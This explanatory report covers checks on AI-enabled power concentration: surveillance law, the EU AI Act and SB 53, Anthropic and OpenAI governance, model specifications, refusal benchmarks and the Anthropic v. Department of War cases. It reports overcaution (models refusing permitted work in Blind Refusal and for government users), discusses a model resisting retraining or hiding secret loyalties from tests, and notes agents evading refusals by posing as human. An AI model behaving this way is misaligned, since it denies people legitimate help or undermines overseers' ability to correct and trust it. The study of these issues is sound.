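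*Chatrie* was about data that police demanded, and the justices didn't decide whether buying the same data is also a search. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that the ruling's logic should extend to purchases. But they doubt that courts will settle the question soon, because people seldom learn that an agency has bought their data and lawsuits take years.

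Congress has had trouble getting basic facts about the data the FBI buys. In March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked the bureau's director, Kash Patel, about Americans' location data. Patel testified that the FBI buys commercial data and that it has produced "some valuable intelligence", but the FBI later said he hadn't confirmed buying any location data. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026) also reports that Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases, arguing that the FBI should be free to buy what anyone else can, especially to find child abusers and cartel leaders. Critics answer that the FBI, unlike a car-hire company with the same data, can arrest people.

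The House of Representatives passed a ban on such purchases in 2024, according to the watchdog group POGO, but the bill stalled. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would ban them unless the agency had a warrant and would renew Section 702 with new limits. Rep. Lofgren's office calls it the most comprehensive surveillance reform in nearly half a century.

### Europe's limits on facial recognition

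Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use these tools to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act.

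A national law has to permit these uses, and a court or independent authority must authorise each one. In an emergency, police can start immediately if they request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they have to stop and delete the results. In London, by contrast, the police themselves decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

The Act is looser about searching recorded footage, which it treats as a "high-risk" use that requires safeguards but isn't banned. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves the date for uses like this to December 2027. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) quotes a warning from Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, that the package would "let loose unsafe AI systems". The Act also exempts systems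 that governments use only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so much of what the Church Committee and Snowden exposed would have fallen outside it.

### What the law demands of frontier developers

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must document how a model works, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

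The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, examine a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which gives officials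 some information about systems the public can't use.

SB 53 doesn't let California block a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 18 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $900 million.

The California law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. A contractor or an engineer in another department who finds evidence of wrongdoing might have less protection. Europe's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

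Both sets of rules deal mainly with dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that, in one of several listed ways, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A chief executive who secretly trained a model to favour one political faction might not cause either kind of harm. Regulators could discover such a model while looking for something else, but no rule requires developers to check for secret loyalties.

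### Proposals made in 2026

Anthropic has been circulating its own federal AI bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that the people evaluating models would need no licence. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

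A good reason to make the government go to court to ban a model is that it would stop officials from banning one merely because they disliked the company. But the company would hold much of the evidence, and a danger that built up over years might never count as imminent. Overriding state laws would be risky if it left the president's appointees as the only regulators. Congress should also be wary of rules drafted by a company that would have to follow them, even if some of its proposals are sound.

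British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain will promote it while chairing the G20, a group of major economies whose declarations aren't legally binding. An agreement that included both the United States and China could still be valuable, because each government fears falling behind if it acts alone.

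Timing is a problem because the G20 leaders are not due to meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Burnham himself as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". The compact's promise of human control also does not specify which humans will have it, so a dictator who personally directed every AI system in the country would satisfy that part.

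### Using power to restrain power

*UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Burnham has also said governments, rather than technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI. But a government strong enough to restrain AI developers may end up with the power it takes from them. An agency that can refuse licences can deny one to a company for criticising the president, and inspectors who can examine a secret model may learn how to use it.

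The oldest safeguard is to divide authority. Suppose that seizing a company's model required approval from three bodies, each of which would approve half of all improper seizures. If they decided independently, all three would approve one improper seizure in eight. If one president could dismiss the heads of all three, they would tend to decide alike, and the share approved would rise towards half. After *Slaughter*, American lawmakers would therefore do better to divide authority among Congress, the courts and the states than among federal agencies.

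Dividing authority among three bodies also makes justified action harder. If each body would independently approve a necessary emergency order 90 percent of the time, all three would approve it only 73 percent of the time. Lawmakers can make such action easier by allowing temporary orders that lapse unless a court confirms them, much as the AI Act does for emergency facial recognition.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would divide power further by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and companies. They want each of the four to check the others in a federal-style system. They argue that AI now has enough influence to need a place in constitutional design, without claiming that it is conscious or a legal person. But an AI system can't check a company or government that controls how it behaves. Their design also assumes a liberal democracy, so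 it offers little help in a country where power is already concentrated.

If there were several independent AI developers, regulators would have other experts to consult when one company claimed that a safety measure was impossible, but they would also have more companies to supervise. Competition does little to stop a government that makes the same improper demand of every developer, so it works best alongside courts that can reject such a demand.

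Public computing capacity could let universities and regulators test models without asking a developer for free computing time. SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Existing public systems are much smaller than the industry's. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 320 times as many at the end of 2025. A system like Isambard-AI can support a lot of independent testing but can't compete in training frontier models. Whoever allocates computing time on such a system can exclude critics, so an independent scientific body would be a safer choice than a minister.

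Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining over data, which would leave less for the state to do. Besides payment, the bargaining groups could demand regular reports on how models are used and limits on what companies do with them. Independent producers who agree on terms together may look like a cartel under competition law, so the researchers ask governments for an explicit exemption.

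The proposal depends on producers' ability to withhold something valuable. They can't take back data that companies have already copied, and if one group refuses a deal, another may accept it. Their position is strongest when they have new information that a company can't easily find elsewhere, such as unpublished scientific measurements or recent local reporting. A successful data union could also become powerful, so its members would need a way to inspect its deals and replace its leaders.

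## Checks inside companies and in the AI systems themselves

A company's directors can learn of a dangerous plan long before a court or regulator does, and they can stop it without a lawsuit. But directors are often not independent enough to stop it, because the executives they supervise may have helped choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to address this problem by letting a body other than the ordinary shareholders pick directors. Both companies have also written rules that forbid their AI models from helping anyone take power illegitimately, and these rules might still work if the directors failed.

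### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects against profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to elect the other three directors.

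Issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' share, which lapses only after fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the public's. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined if they agree. The seven also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, roughly a tenth of the company in total, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. After doing so, they would together own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still have most of the votes.

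The sale moved power from investors to founders. Before the sale, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong writer loops. The founders' share now controls all three seats.

A large enough majority of investors could once also abolish the Trust, according to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that Gioino (2026) describes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried thought this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared dismissal wouldn't go too far. Public shareholders now have at most 49.9 percent of the general votes, so they can't reach a supermajority of those votes without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees,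 acting together, are the ones who can overrule the Trust.

Employees can have a say over one board seat, held by a "designated" director. When the Trust picks this director, or dismisses them without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can object and put the decision to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The Trust is therefore sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders.

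The Trust had only three directors on the board in October 2026, because one of its seats had been empty since May. That left the board evenly split between the Trust's directors and those chosen by others, and under the rules before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The Trust would therefore have to stop decisions through its directors. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and the founders helped select the first trustees. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic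 Goes Public* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or his delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

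| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects and removes most directors | The Trust (four of seven) | The Foundation (all) |
| Who elects the rest | The founders, through their special share | Nobody else |
| Who can object to those choices | A board committee and then the staff, for one Trust seat | No comparable staff vote |
| Who outside management can halt a release | No explicit rule that Frazier could find | The Foundation's safety committee |

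On paper, the Foundation is much stronger than the Trust. Fried doubts that it is independent, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board and, he says, Altman selected them. To block a product launch, directors who had approved it at one board's meeting would have to veto it at the other's. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The tax-law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed, because it has to disclose so little.

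OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A later independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety. The board had clear legal authority to remove Altman, but it couldn't keep him out because it couldn't run the company without its staff.

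Fried and Reiter found only one other company that had given directors the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social aims. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. It then overrode the board, gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, and eventually spun off the whole ice-cream business.

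Two of the three companies have faced a serious conflict, and in both, using the power did so much damage that other people found a way around it. Anthropic's Trust has not yet faced a comparable test, and three companies are far too few to show how such arrangements usually end.

### Staff who object

The OpenAI revolt shows how much power employees can have, although they used it to reinstate their chief executive rather than to limit his power. In 2026 the best-known dissenters at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

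By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then urged other staff who put safety first to leave the frontier developers.

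Following Bengio's advice can weaken the checks inside a company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when the members who care most about an organisation's quality leave, those who remain complain less. An employee who resigns can tell the public something important, but only once, and the company loses someone who might have refused a bad order later. Staff who stay also have less leverage if AI systems can do their work. Microsoft and OpenAI's investors would have worried much less about 770 people threatening to quit if software could have replaced most of those employees.

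On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories.

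Anthropic had set out its position on pausing in the prospectus. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company, but thinks slowing development is useful only if the whole industry slows down. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman took a similar position on 30 November, when they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful rival, but every company can use the same argument to continue until all the others have agreed to stop.

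### What the companies' rules for models say about power

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI models should behave. Developers use it in training, so it can influence the models even in conversations that no employee sees. Anthropic calls the specification for its Claude models a constitution and published the current version in January 2026. In it, Anthropic warns, as Forethought does, that AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate used to obstruct a seizure of power. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with one, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

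The constitution suggests judging legitimacy by how someone gains power, whether anyone can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Winning an election or building a better product is a fair process, while fraud, coercion and ignoring a country's constitutional limits are not. The constitution also places an absolute ban on the model helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. The ban is for flagrant cases, and the model has to use judgement in all the others.

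OpenAI's Model Spec covers some of the same topics more briefly. It rules out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding people's participation in civic life. Most of the document describes a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then instructions from users. The Spec relies less than the constitution does on the model's view of who deserves power.

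The difference would matter most in gradual cases. Suppose a minister asks a model to draft a decree postponing an election by six months because of a flood. The postponement might be lawful and sensible, or it might be how a government begins to abolish elections. The constitution's questions would focus on whether a court can review the decree and whether parliament set the new date. A general ban on eroding civic participation gives less guidance, but it leaves less room for a company's political opinions to decide what a government may do.

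### AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard in *Law-Following AI*. They want developers to design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. They call an agent that is loyal to its user but indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". Their proposal would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They are particularly concerned about agents that work for governments.

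The law has an important advantage over a company's constitution because the company didn't write it. In a democracy, voters can change the law through their representatives, and courts can interpret it. Giving the law priority would also resolve the conflict in Forethought's example of robot soldiers trained to obey both the president and the law.

But a lawful order can still be part of a power grab. An elected leader who fills the courts with supporters one vacancy at a time may never break a law, and those courts will then decide which of the leader's later orders are legal. Law-following AI is therefore a much better defence against a sudden coup than against a slow one, and in a dictatorship it could help enforce the dictator's laws. A model could avoid this only by sometimes judging whether a law should be obeyed, and the proposal is meant to limit that discretion.

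### How often models refuse to help people gain power

Specifications describe what developers want, and researchers have begun to measure what models do. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) wrote 576 requests for help in changing who has power and 192 control requests. The control requests would not change anyone's power but were of kinds models often refuse, such as dark fiction or an explanation of how a scam works. The team tested 24 models on all 768 requests, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

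The requests about power varied in setting, from families to diplomacy, in how powerful the user already was, and in whether an individual, a group or a whole society would lose power. Every message asked plainly for help but named no method, so a model couldn't refuse on the grounds that the method was harmful.

| Request | What would happen | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
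| Disempowerment | Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Nobody's power changes | 20.3% |

Of the three types of power-shifting request, all 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often. A power grab combines a gain for the user with a loss for someone else, and models refused it about 6 percentage points more often than the refusal rates for those two parts added together. Refusals of power grabs also rose from 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power to 41.3 percent when a society would. Refusals of control requests showed no such trend, so the models were probably responding to how many people would lose power rather than to large-scale topics in general.

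Refusal rates varied widely between models. Across all four types, the least strict model refused 1.3 percent of requests and the strictest 35.2 percent. Someone who wants help with a power grab can therefore use a less strict model, provided it is capable enough. The models showed only a weak tendency to refuse established and dominant users more often, although a check on concentrated power should be most sensitive to how powerful the user already is.

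Martorell and colleagues then assigned nationalities to the users and the people they targeted, and swapped those nationalities. Models were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. When nobody would lose, they slightly favoured American users. They showed no overall bias for or against China, although they resisted helping Chinese users take power from China's allies or from neutral countries. American and Chinese models had similar biases, and the control requests showed none.

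The bias was small. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. The effect was much stronger when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which roughly doubled the odds of refusal for all three types of power request. An agent could easily avoid the extra refusals by pretending to be human.

Martorell and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They sent each request once, as a single message, so the results don't show what a persistent user could get. They switched off the models' reasoning, and an early check on eight models suggests that models refuse less often when they reason. One AI judge graded all 495,936 responses. It agreed with the majority of human graders on 88 percent of a sample of 60, but that sample was all in English. China's allies in the study were also poorer and less democratic than America's, so it is hard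 to separate the effect of geopolitics from those of wealth and democracy.

PowerBench also can't show how often the models were right to refuse. Its requests involve legal means, and many attempts to gain power are acceptable, such as competing for a licence that a rival company holds. Even taking power from a whole society's current leaders might mean winning an election. A refusal rate of 100 percent would therefore be a bad result. Because the messages don't say how the user would gain power, a model can't apply the constitution's question about fair process.

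### Refusing to break unjust rules

AI systems can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to help people trying to resist power. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model versions from seven families on 1,290 invented requests for help evading rules. In most of the requests, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was unfairly applied, or deserved an exception. One of the invented users was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The team removed cases where a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule.

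Models refused 75.4 percent of requests to evade rules that didn't deserve obedience. They refused about 96 percent when the rule was fair, so they did make some distinction. They helped most often against illegitimate authorities, but still only 32.9 percent of the time.

The 75.4 percent figure includes answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but didn't help with the request. PowerBench counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no significant help, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable. Some of the refusals in *Blind Refusal* may also have been justified, because a method for evading a bad rule can be dangerous if other people use it. But models still refused 59.6 percent of the requests that remained after Pattison and colleagues set aside those an AI check had flagged for this reason.

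In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed and then refused anyway. The human reviewers thought the AI judge credited models with this too often, so the true share is probably lower. The models date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones.

Simply making models refuse less wouldn't solve the problem. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests to evade bad rules, the highest rate in the study, but it also helped with a third of requests to evade fair ones. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused too often, helping with at most 10.8 percent of requests to evade bad rules.

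An AI system that strictly obeys rules favours people who already have power, because they usually wrote the rules. A censor can legally ask a model to sort a thousand articles under the press law, but a journalist who wants to publish one that the law bans has to break it. A model that respects all rules equally will therefore help the censor and refuse the journalist. The same bias exists on a smaller scale between landlords and tenants or employers and staff.

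There is a good argument for some of this caution. A model can't check a user's story, and anyone who wants to evade a fair rule can call it unjust. Pattison and colleagues removed that difficulty by making every injustice obvious, but injustice is seldom obvious in real disputes. A developer that trained its model to decide which laws deserve obedience would also gain a great deal of political influence in every country where people use the model. It may be reasonable for a model to explain how people have resisted censorship more readily than it takes action on a user's behalf, since a user who receives an explanation still has to decide what to do.

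### Can the people who write a rule remove it?

A rule that restrains a developer's model may do little to restrain the developer. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to refuse improper requests, even from Anthropic, but it also asks Claude not to resist retraining. There are good safety reasons for the second request, since a model that resisted retraining could keep a dangerous flaw for ever. But itTI leaves the final decision to whoever controls the training. A chief executive whom Claude refused could order engineers to train a version that complied. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

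Companies sometimes remove their own rules. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause without needing any outsider's approval, and the main consequence for the company was criticism. Developers of open-weight models have even less control, because anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing requests.

The objection applies most strongly to a company's leaders and much less to everyone else. A general, a minister or a corporate customer usually can't retrain a closed model, so a refusal is an obstacle unless they can find another supplier. If they are the opportunists Forethought describes, even a delay may stop them.

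Under the rule, a company's leaders can't just type an instruction. They need people to prepare the training data, run the training, test the result and hide the records. If this took ten engineers and each independently had a 1 percent chance of refusing or reporting it, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one would do so. If each had a 10 percent chance, the figure would be about 65 percent. The rule's value therefore depends heavily on who works at the company and whether they can safely speak up. That value would fall if AI systems did the engineers' work, unless those systems also refused. A secret loyalty would be even harder to catch, because the model could follow the published rules in every test.

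A rule is harder to remove when someone outside the company has to agree. Changing the Trust's powers requires substantial agreement among several parties, but these include the founders and the trustees they helped to choose. OpenAI's agreement with California binds the company more firmly, but Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to loosen the terms in order to sell shares. A contract also gives the customer a say, but when the customer is a government, as with Anthropic's limits on military use, it may be the one that wants the rule removed.

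## A test case: Anthropic against the US Department of War

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and for about two years it accepted Anthropic's limits on how it could use them. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told the company to drop those limits. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work. Two courts have since ruled on whether the government could do that.

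### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of the negotiations is in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Before the dispute, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version of Claude, with looser rules than the commercial one. By January 2026 those rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

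The department wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording added to all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the remaining two in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

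Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

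On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts, from renting Anthropic the computers it uses.

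The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael produced on the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal designation the day after that. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes, and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, largely by citing existing law and department policy. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that these protections were "safety theater". A limit that cites department policy changes whenever the department rewrites that policy, but OpenAI's version had the advantage that the department had signed it.

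### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude risky suppliers from the military's national-security systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law, gives federal agencies a similar power. Any challenge under it goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

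In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the docket, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war.

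### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She first examined the danger described in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the department tests before deciding whether to use it.

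The government then stopped relying on that danger and argued that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future model. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that Anthropic differed from them because it had questioned the department and criticised it in public.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, which are very different from a company openly insisting on a contract term and offering to leave if the customer won't accept it.

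She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The memo said the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in his post, Hegseth accused the company of arrogance. The same usage limits had caused no recorded security concern in two years. Lin found nothing in the record to support the government's argument that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

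The government's procedure was also poor. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none. Department rules also called for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

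The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one argument, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused less on sabotage than on the chance that Claude would refuse to work. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority thought the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would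 perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

The majority rejected the free-speech claim. In its view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused to agree to an essential contract term, not because of what the company had said about regulating AI. The majority rejected the procedural claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them.

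Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Clearinghouse says her dissent depended on the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Its summary says she argued that Anthropic met the definition, but this must be a mistake, since that was the majority's position.

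### Why the courts disagreed

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main danger considered | Secret sabotage | A model that won't do what the military needs |
| Reason for the exclusion | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt enough |

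The courts disagree partly because the two laws are worded differently, so each court could be right about its own statute. The older law covers adversaries, which would exclude a friendly American company, while section 4713 covers any person, including a company. Section 4713 also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, a looser phrase than the older law's "otherwise subvert". Training a model to refuse certain requests could count as manipulating how it operates, even if the developer announces it.

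The two courts' statements about the Constitution are harder to reconcile, because both were judging the same few days of events. Lin put great weight on the insults in the president's and Hegseth's posts and on the memo's complaints about the press. The D.C. Circuit treated the dispute as a failed negotiation. The government's conduct can support either view. Michael's "very close" email suggests that he didn't really think Anthropic was a saboteur, which is how Lin read it. But if the department was worried only about the two limits, it would make sense for it to keep negotiating to remove them. The military could also need Claude badly enough to consider forcing Anthropic to supply it, and still distrust Anthropic's conditions.

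That defence works only for the danger the D.C. Circuit considered. In California, the government said it feared secret tampering regardless of what the contract allowed, so signing it wouldn't have removed that danger. This fear makes it hard to explain why the department would want a deal at all.

The courts also disagreed about how much the evidence of refusals proved. In California, the government repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. Still, the refusals show that a developer's training choices can interfere with legitimate government work, and a soldier who encountered a refusal during an attack couldn't wait for a fix.

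The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to many suppliers besides Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under this reasoning such restrictions could make a supplier a risk. The secretary would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but judges who defer to him on those questions will seldom overrule him. The technology trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when congressional records describe the threats Congress had in mind.

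### What the rulings allow, and what comes next

Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The department can't stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the rulings lift the president's ban on civilian agencies using Claude. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

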